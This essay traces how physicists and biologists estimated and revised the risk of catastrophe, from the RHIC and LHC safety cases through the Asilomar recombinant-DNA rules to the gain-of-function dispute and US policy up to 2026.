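The first version of the safety review for Brookhaven's RHIC collider relied on upper bounds on the risk of catastrophe, inferred from the Moon's survival. The weakest bound was about 1 in 10,000, which the reviewers said still left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicist Adrian Kent objected that nobody would normally call a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable. The reviewers then improved the bounds tenfold, deleted the reassurances and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) described this as shifting their ground considerably. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorization from the government, although officials had relied partly on the original version.

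Kent multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive. The bound of 2 × 10^-8 from supernovae allows an expected 120 deaths, and the lunar bound of 10^-5 allows 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders. British policy on radioactive waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of roughly 10^-15 a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10^-22.

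De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others involved in the decision proposed an "asteroid test", which would accept any risk smaller than that of extinction by asteroid, perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. That seems right, and so does the multiplication, but the figure of 120 deaths is based on a bound, the largest risk that the evidence leaves open, so it is not a forecast. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero.

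The lunar bounds are also less firm than they look. Each bound is the level of risk at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during the Moon's lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only modest evidence against a risk that large.

Kent set the theoretical arguments aside, so the criticism doesn't apply to the case the reviewers finally relied on. That left open how much to trust a theoretical argument that seems conclusive to the people best qualified to judge it.

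### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

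P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better calculation hardly reduces it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the more powerful successor in Geneva to Brookhaven's collider, was below 10^-40. If that figure replaces the one in a billion, the total is still one in a million.

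One in a thousand is a reasonable allowance for error. The supernova argument takes about thirty steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. Weapons designers at Los Alamos knew their physics and the stakes, but they predicted 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo test in 1954 and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The Brookhaven safety case also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but that evidence is poor because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at less than 10^-12 a year.

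The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what its value should be, and their example depends on it. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would add almost nothing to the risk. The Brookhaven reviewers would say that a mistake in a proof that strangelets are harmless doesn't make them deadly. The formula shows why a figure like 2 × 10^-35 can't be taken as the probability of disaster, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

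A second argument helps much more than a more precise calculation. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, independently of the first, both fail only once in a million, and the total risk in the example falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. If the second argument fails in half the cases where the first does, because both depend on the same theory, the risk only halves. Kent had made a similar point about Brookhaven, where the lunar and supernova bounds needed assumptions from the theory they were supposed to support.

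The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it included two fallback arguments. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. This third argument also avoids most of Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, since people would be around to notice if those stars were missing.

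Physicists eventually gathered evidence of this kind on the atmosphere question too. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the answer mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the nuclei fused less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, which widened the safety margin. Work on the hydrogen bomb provided more evidence. The physicists at Berkeley had expected a fission bomb to ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses far more easily than nitrogen. Bethe told Horgan that igniting deuterium turned out to be very difficult, even for people who were trying.

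## How did biologists come to think gene splicing safer than they had warned?

Biologists in the early 1970s could not calculate what a gut bacterium might do with genes from a tumor virus, whereas physicists had been able to calculate whether a bomb would ignite the air before they tested one. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and strict rules followed two years later. By the fall of 1977 Berg no longer thought the danger serious, and by 1982 most of the rules were gone. The evidence for the change was good but did not cover everything people had feared, and the threat of a new law strongly influenced when Berg spoke up.

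### A tumor virus in the gut

Berg's laboratory was learning to make *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look like tumor cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan at a summer course and telephoned Berg to object. In an interview with Discover, Berg recalled that he first told the caller to go to hell, then decided that he couldn't know the experiment was completely safe, so he postponed it.

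Biologists already had evidence about part of this fear. Around 1960, several million people received polio vaccine contaminated with the tumor virus SV40, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in monkey cells. In January 1973, about a hundred scientists reviewed the dangers of tumor viruses at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The available records showed no change in the rate or type of cancer among vaccine recipients, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy. That was reassuring about the virus, but it did not show what would happen if bacteria carried the virus's genes from one person to another.

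A few months later Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that made splicing much easier. Other laboratories began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Some laboratories wanted to do the tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The fear was that a laboratory strain of *E. coli* would acquire a tumor gene and reach somebody's gut, that it or other bacteria it passed the gene to would spread,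 and that cancer would become more common. The eleven signers wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They included Boyer, his collaborator Stanley Cohen, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The moratorium was voluntary, but everyone observed it.

### Rules for an unknown danger

About 150 scientists from 13 countries returned to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Watson called for ending it without the detailed restrictions that one panel had proposed. Maxine Singer, an organizer, asked what had changed in six months. In the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1976), which he directed, Watson wrote that nobody could effectively regulate work with known pathogens, so nobody could write logical rules for dangers that were even harder to measure. New evidence had not persuaded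 him, and his argument against the rules left open how large the danger was.

On the third evening, lawyers spoke about negligence, liability and the possibility of the secretary of labor controlling the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next day they approved the organizers' statement with only four or five hands raised against it. Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among the dissenters. Cohen objected to voting on a text he had not seen in its exact wording.

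Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. They described their risk ratings as provisional, to be revised "upward or downward" with experience. They also listed the open questions on which researchers would need evidence: whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them, and whether that DNA could infect animals.

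The NIH turned the proposal into guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria, with more worrying experiments needing higher levels on both. The laboratory scale ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. The bacterial scale began at EK1, the standard laboratory strain K-12. EK2 required a version so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside, and EK3 required animal feeding tests to confirm that version's safety.

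The rules also slowed the search for evidence because they restricted experiments that might be dangerous. Fredrickson points out that those were the experiments that could show whether the danger was real.

### What could K-12 do?

In June 1977 about fifty specialists, many of them experts on infectious disease, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether *E. coli* K-12 could become an epidemic strain. To do so, it would have to survive in the gut, cause disease and pass from person to person. K-12 was badly equipped for all of this. Researchers had grown it in laboratories since the 1920s, and when volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. Even genes deliberately added from disease-causing bacteria had not made it cause disease, so a random piece of foreign DNA seemed very unlikely to. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the meeting's papers as *Risk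 Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*.

Much of this reasoning was available at Asilomar. Two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented evidence there that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one panel had made similar calculations. Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb this work. Most of the experts there also lacked the relevant experience. When Anderson asked which members of the panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted to having too little experience. The Falmouth meeting changed the assessment partly because it included people who knew how gut infections work.

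The participants agreed much more about K-12 itself than about the genes it might carry. Some later objected that the public summary made the consensus sound broader than it was, because hardier strains might still pick up recombinant plasmids from K-12.

### Feeding bacteria to mice

The polyoma experiments tested a later step, whether an animal would catch a tumor virus if bacteria carrying the virus's DNA got inside it. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH chose polyoma because it infects mice easily and can cause tumors in rodents, so even a weak effect ought to show. They exposed mice to bacteria carrying the viral DNA and compared the effects with those of the bare DNA and the whole virus. In 1974, Berg's group had asked scientists to defer this kind of experiment.

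In 1979 the team reported that mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), found that injected bare viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram of the DNA was typically enough to infect them, but mice that ate microgram amounts, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. Scientists who handled the whole virus, as many had done on open benches, were taking the greater risk.

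Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, though much less readily than the virus did. Critics argued that splicing might therefore create a new, if inefficient, route of infection. They also had fears that infection tests could not settle. In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), critics warned of gut bacteria producing insulin inside people. That would require no viral infection, only a gene that worked inside a bacterium, which was what companies hoping to manufacture insulin wanted.

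| Feared event | Evidence by 1979 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| K-12 becomes an epidemic strain | The evidence reviewed at Falmouth made this very unlikely | Hardier strains that acquire its plasmids, and species other than *E. coli* |
| Bacteria infect an animal with a tumor virus | Mice did not catch polyoma from bacteria they swallowed | Human viruses, and cancers that take decades to appear |
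| Gut bacteria make a harmful hormone or toxin | The polyoma experiments did not test this | How much they would make, and how long they would persist |

The evidence on K-12 also eased the third fear, since a bacterium that soon leaves the gut cannot make insulin there for long. But that left two of the three reassurances dependent on K-12's weakness, and neither would apply if researchers used a hardier host.

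### A retraction in four drafts

Before the polyoma results appeared, Berg and other signers were already preparing to withdraw their warning. On September 13, 1977, less than three months after Falmouth, Berg (1977) sent four versions of a public letter to the microbiologist Daniel Nathans, another signer. Several bills to regulate the research were before Congress, and Berg had just heard that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing one of them. "Perhaps our letter will not be needed", he wrote. Norton Zinder, also a signer, wanted to wait until the controversy had died down somewhat. In February 1978, when a new bill was circulating in the House, Nathans (1978) agreed that it was time to speak publicly.

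Berg's *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)* describes the signers' earlier fears as exaggerated. It cites the experts' agreement about K-12, signs that similar gene exchanges happen in nature, and more than 250 studies without apparent harm. Nathans accepted the revised estimate of the danger, but he questioned a claim about the scientific benefits and asked whether researchers had isolated one of the genes mentioned.

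The 250 studies were the weakest part of the case. If each had carried a 1% chance of visible harm, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 8%. At 0.1% per study, it would have been 78%, so the absence of visible harm ruled out only fairly large risks. Researchers had also done many of the experiments under precautions prompted by the warning, and any resulting cancer might have taken years to appear. The evidence about K-12 did not have these problems.

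In a letter to Senator Harrison Schmitt, Berg (1979) wrote that "our earlier concerns are no longer warranted" and that society had more to fear from government intrusion in research than from recombinant DNA. But he did not apologize for the 1974 letter. He said the signers had never been convinced that disaster was imminent, and had wanted someone to examine the risk before the research went ahead at full speed. That agrees with what they wrote in 1974. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg later suggested that the technology's success may owe much to this early caution.

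Berg thus retired the scenario but defended the decision to raise it. Watson had turned against the precautions within months, before researchers had assembled the evidence that persuaded Berg.

### Congress, Cambridge and Genentech

Scientists had hoped that Asilomar would calm the public, but newspapers ran alarming headlines, and Kennedy held the first hearings two months later, according to Time. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether to allow the research. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* lists Singer among the research's defenders and the biologists Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard among its critics. The city halted some experiments for several months, and other towns debated controls. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next few years, but none became law.

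These threats gave scientists a reason to publicize reassuring evidence and to say little about the questions it didn't answer. Scientists also worried about rivals. Berg complained to Schmitt that an experiment required months of paperwork before it could begin, and said that some leading American scientists were moving their work to foreign laboratories.

Financial incentives also favored judging gene splicing safer. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic splicing technique in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before Asilomar (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). It argued that a patent would help it control how safely others used the method. Boyer, one of the two inventors, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its scientists joined a race to clone the insulin gene. Researchers at Boyer's university broke the safety rules during that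 race, so commercial competition does not seem to have made everyone more careful.

Boyer had an obvious financial interest in lighter rules. It is less clear whether Berg did. He knew about the patent application, but some Stanford biochemists objected to it, and his letters are about laboratory research and legislation. The dates suggest that politics determined when the signers prepared their statement, much as bad publicity had prompted Drexler's, but they do not show that politics produced the new estimate, which the experts at Falmouth supported for other reasons.

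### Taking the rules apart

The first substantial relaxation of the 1976 guidelines came at the end of 1978, a year and a half after Falmouth. The guidelines allowed for amendments, but LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on the NIH committee that oversaw them, thought they lacked a clear procedure for timely revision. He wrote in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that proposals to relax the rules could therefore look like attempts to violate them. An activist health secretary and members of Congress who favored a new agency may also have slowed the revision.

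The 1978 revision eased many requirements and came with a committee that included more members from outside science. Berg was not satisfied, and two weeks after the revision's publication he cited it in his letter to Schmitt as evidence that the health secretary wanted more regulation. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to call for caution, worried that the committee was becoming a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

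Further changes in 1980 moved most work with K-12 to the lowest levels of containment. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organizers of Asilomar supported proposals to abolish the committee they had requested and make the rules voluntary. Fredrickson instead relaxed the rules further and kept the committee. By about 1982 the committee had largely finished the job it was given at Asilomar, and local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. Walters estimated that the episode had delayed the research by two or three years at most, and considered the caution reasonable given what people knew in 1975.

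### Did the scientists ask too narrow a question?

Some critics had objected to the terms of the debate from the beginning. At Asilomar, the activist group Science for the People distributed an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that the organizers had excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Yi cites later historians who thought leaving these out reduced a question about power and ethics to one about laboratory accidents. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, a study of how controls rose and fell in the United States and Britain, Wright (2016) rejects the idea that policy simply followed the scientific facts, since much uncertainty remained when governments dismantled the controls.

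Berg replied in 1979 that the controversy should have remained mainly a scientific one, and that the country needed "People for Science". A better defense of narrowing the question to safety is that it allowed evidence to change the answer. Laboratories needed rules for experiments they were about to do, and biologists could find out whether K-12 survives in the gut. No experiment on mice could settle who should own genes or whether anyone should alter a child's.

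The critics were right that it did not justify treating the answer as a verdict on the whole technology. Some of the omitted questions were also technical, such as what hormone-producing bacteria might do. The committee later took up some of the omitted questions. It reviewed companies' plans for large-scale production from 1980, and a few years later it began drafting guidance for human gene therapy experiments, with ethicists taking part.

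The lower estimate of the risk has held up. Fredrickson reported in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared, and by 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. But much of the early reassurance came from the weakness of one laboratory strain, which did not help resolve biologists' later disagreement about experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous.

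## Why has the dispute over gain-of-function research not settled?

As policymakers use the term, gain-of-function research alters a virus or other infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Researchers hope to learn how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. In the catastrophe scenario, an enhanced pathogen infects someone in a laboratory, spreads outside and causes a pandemic. Biologists have argued about this since 2011. American policy has changed direction several times, but few advocates on either side have changed their minds, because the most important steps in this scenario are hard to test and data on laboratory accidents are sparse.

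The term "gain-of-function" is vague, which makes agreement harder. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, trace it to a controversy over two bird flu experiments and report that no definition has been widely accepted since.

### "One of the most dangerous viruses you can make"

By early 2012, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The journalist Jon Cohen (2012) reports in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* that the conference newspaper quoted Fouchier as calling the result "very bad news, indeed"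 and saying the virus spread as easily as seasonal flu, and that in November he told *Science* it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had made a related but less virulent virus.

In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the U.S. government on research that others could misuse, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Fouchier objected that the threat was "not as big as everybody thinks" because recreating the virus would take a large, highly skilled team and special facilities (AFP, *Killer flu virus threat over-hyped*, 2011). He was disputing how easily someone could misuse the research, and had not yet said that the virus itself was less dangerous.

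At a public meeting in Washington on February 29, 2012, Ron Fouchier said that ferrets that caught his modified H5N1 virus through the air did not die or become severely ill, and that they passed it on less readily than ferrets with seasonal flu. He concluded that the virus could not yet spread the way seasonal or pandemic flu does, which contradicted his reported remarks in Malta. He also thought the 60% death rate for H5N1 in people was too high because mild cases go uncounted, and that past seasonal flu might give people some protection. Michael Osterholm, a member of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, replied that only animal experiments supported the claim about protection.

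Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both experiments, told *Science* that this revision was "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about understanding the old data clearly. Fouchier did not respond when the magazine asked why he had described the virus so differently in Malta. *Science* contacted seven of the board's 23 members, and all seven said that what they had heard so far did not change their views.

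### What the board said had changed

A month later the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions from Fouchier's after further corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not allow anyone to do great harm soon. New information from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Withholding the papers might also damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on.

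The six dissenters had read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as deadly as its parent. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help surveillance soon, since H5N1 might evolve differently in nature. None of the six ferrets that caught the virus through the air died, but Lipsitch and Inglesby later calculated that with so few animals the true death rate could have been as high as 46%, so the experiment could not settle the disagreement over how deadly the virus was.

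Osterholm, one of the dissenters, charged in a leaked letter that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to obtain a reversal, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), published by CIDRAP, which he directs. Outsiders cannot easily judge the charge, because the board met in closed session and some of its information was secret. The original advice also posed a practical problem, since experts convened by the World Health Organization had concluded that nobody could quickly set up a way to share the missing details only with people who needed them.

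The reversal was about publication, and so mainly about the risk of misuse. It did not settle whether laboratories should do such experiments. The board said that this kind of work first needed a detailed analysis of risks and benefits, and that there were no guidelines for doing that analysis.

### Forty million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, offered a sample of such an analysis, for accidents only. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard and Thomas Inglesby worked at a center for health security. They began with infections in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. Workers there had caught 4 infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start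 an uncontrolled outbreak. The product is the yearly chance that a laboratory working with such a virus causes a pandemic:

0.002 × (0.05 to 0.6) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1%

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die. They put the worst case at 1.4 billion deaths. They printed the best case as 2 million, apparently a slip, since their inputs give about 17 million and their final result fits that figure. Multiplying the death toll by the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year gives an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Nearly every laboratory-year would pass without any deaths, and the average is high only because a rare pandemic would kill so many people.

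Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, recalculated the first two links for his own laboratory and concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. His yearly probability is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows where the difference comes from and how they answered each step in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

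| Fouchier's change | Risk falls by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 4 recorded infections involved a virus, and his laboratory has only 10 workers | 14 | Seeing no cases does not show that the rate is so low |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 3 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
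| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | They may not work against an altered virus |
| Vaccine and drugs make an infected worker less contagious | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, if someone notices the infection in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and someone must notice the exposure |
| The virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 | This undercuts the reason for doing the experiments |

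Only the first row depends on accident records, and it accounts for a small part of the gap. The records are also weak evidence. If the true rate of viral infections were 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years. That total counts level 3 laboratories together with others, so both sides agree that the calculated rate is probably too low for level 3. Records from laboratories at Fauci's institute gave a higher figure of 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every hundred full-time workers.

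Most of the gap comes from how much safety measures are assumed to reduce the risk. A laboratory with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff is surely safer than an average one, as Fouchier argued, but he multiplied the effects of the safeguards together as if each would fail independently. If nobody notices an exposure, neither the drugs nor the quarantine can help. In three accidents at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that became public in 2014, staff sent material out of high-containment laboratories in the mistaken belief that it was harmless or uncontaminated. The safeguards in the original laboratory could not protect people who handled the material elsewhere.

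Suppose that such a mistake defeats every safeguard in just one of every hundred infections that Fouchier started from, and that the virus then has a 60% chance of spreading. The yearly risk from this route alone is

0.00014 × 0.01 × 0.6 ≈ 1 in 1.2 million

That is almost 30,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate, even though it uses his reading of the accident records. As in the formula of Ord and colleagues, nearly all the risk comes from the rare case in which the reasoning is wrong. The 33 billion years therefore cannot be right as an estimate of the real danger, even for a very good laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure may also be wrong, because it combines the accident rate of ordinary laboratories with the highest chance of spread and a death rate that a virus adapted to people might not have.

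A more recent simulation gives some support to their figures for spread. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) modeled a virus like the early Covid-19 virus. One infected laboratory worker led to at least 50 infections in 42% of runs. Testing staff five times a week and isolating those who tested positive cut this to 12% under favorable assumptions, less than a fourfold reduction. This makes it harder to believe that quarantine reliably cuts the risk a hundredfold, although the virus modeled was not H5N1 and an outbreak of 50 is not a pandemic.

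Fouchier also argued that flu pandemics have arisen about every thirty years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 14 laboratories doing this kind of bird flu research in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, these would together have a 0.14% to 1.4% chance of causing a pandemic each year, compared with about 3% from nature. Even by the critics' figures, nature is the more likely source, but at the upper end of their range it is only about twice as likely.

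### Are ferrets good stand-ins for people?

The last row of the table also bears on whether the research is useful. Researchers had justified the experiments by saying that ferrets could show which bird viruses might cause a human pandemic. If viruses that spread among ferrets often spread poorly among people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less reliable for identifying pandemic threats. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered the possibility that only a quarter of the viruses made in such experiments would be dangerous to humans. That would cut their risk estimate to a quarter, which they still considered exceptionally high. It would also mean that health officials who relied on the experiments were responding to harmless strains three times out of four.

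The argument is good, but it also constrains the critics, who cannot dismiss ferrets as a guide to people when discussing benefits and then treat every ferret result as a human threat when discussing risks. Their position is not quite that inconsistent, because a precaution can be worthwhile against a danger that is merely possible, whereas surveillance needs predictions that are right fairly often.

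Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015) partly tested this link in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, which compared 240 estimates of how flu spreads in ferrets and people. Differences between flu subtypes in ferrets explained 66% of the differences in people. Ferrets are evidently informative, so both the danger and the usefulness of the experiments are real. But the human estimates come from viruses that people have caught, and nobody can ethically check a laboratory-made virus in the same way.

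The 2009 flu pandemic was a small test of the benefits of gain-of-function research. The virus lacked a mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign, so surveillance based on that mutation might have missed it. Defenders of the research could cite CDC scientists, who said they had used mutations from ferret studies to decide where to send teams in Cambodia and to judge the threat from another bird flu. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knows whether those decisions were better as a result, because no one has ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

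### Five policies in twelve years

In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The NIH identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The pause followed two of the CDC accidents, which probably contributed to it. The accidents were new evidence of how safeguards can fail, but they didn't show how often this happens.

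During the pause, the government commissioned an assessment of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and adopted a framework under which a federal panel reviewed proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. The panel had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks, without a numerical threshold for either. Reviewers could therefore follow the same rule and reach opposite decisions, depending on which of the rival estimates from 2014 and 2015 they accepted.

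In May 2024, the White House extended special review to more experiments. The Covid-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded work in Wuhan, China, prompted the change, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and regretted only that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research.

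A year later President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. The White House approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that could make an agent more harmful in any of several listed ways and "could result in significant negative societal consequences" (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Agencies had 90 days to set up an independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Suspended projects were to stay suspended until both were in place.

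Supporters say that some experiments are so risky that no benefit could justify them. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, made that case in *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), adds that one clear standard will replace several "complex and subjective" ones and restore public trust. It also says the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

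Microbiologists object that the categories are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead. The 2025 suspensions support the complaint about breadth. They stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it hardly fits a scenario in which one infected worker starts an uncontrollable pandemic.

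Even Lipsitch was unsure what the new policy would do. In an article excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His view of the danger has changed much less than the rules have. In 2015 he wanted to stop all research that creates potential pandemic pathogens, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*, and he was still calling for stricter controls in 2026.

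None of the changes since 2017 followed a new measurement of how often laboratories infect their workers. In its summary, ASPR justifies the ban by the size of the possible harm and gives no accident rate. A government may reasonably ban research for that reason if it considers the benefits small. But neither the ban nor the end of the pause in 2017 is evidence that the likelihood of accidents had changed.

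### What Covid-19 added

The pandemic showed how much harm a new respiratory virus can do even when it kills a far smaller share of the people it infects than H5N1 does. This is evidence about the size of a catastrophe, but the two sides already disagreed more about its probability. The pandemic also made many more people care about laboratory safety.

The Covid-19 pandemic did not supply an agreed example of an enhanced virus escaping from a laboratory. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Proof of an animal origin would not reduce the risk of a laboratory accident. If the virus were shown to have come from a laboratory, that would be strong evidence that an accident can cause a pandemic, but it would leave open whether researchers had enhanced the virus or only collected it. This matters because a ban on gain-of-function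 research addresses only enhancement. An accident in Wuhan also would not refute Fouchier's calculation, which covered one laboratory in Rotterdam.

Smaller accidents are better documented. SARS caused laboratory-associated outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found a clear but small risk from laboratory accidents. These records show that escapes happen, but to estimate how often, researchers would also need to know how many laboratories did comparable work and how many accidents nobody noticed or reported.

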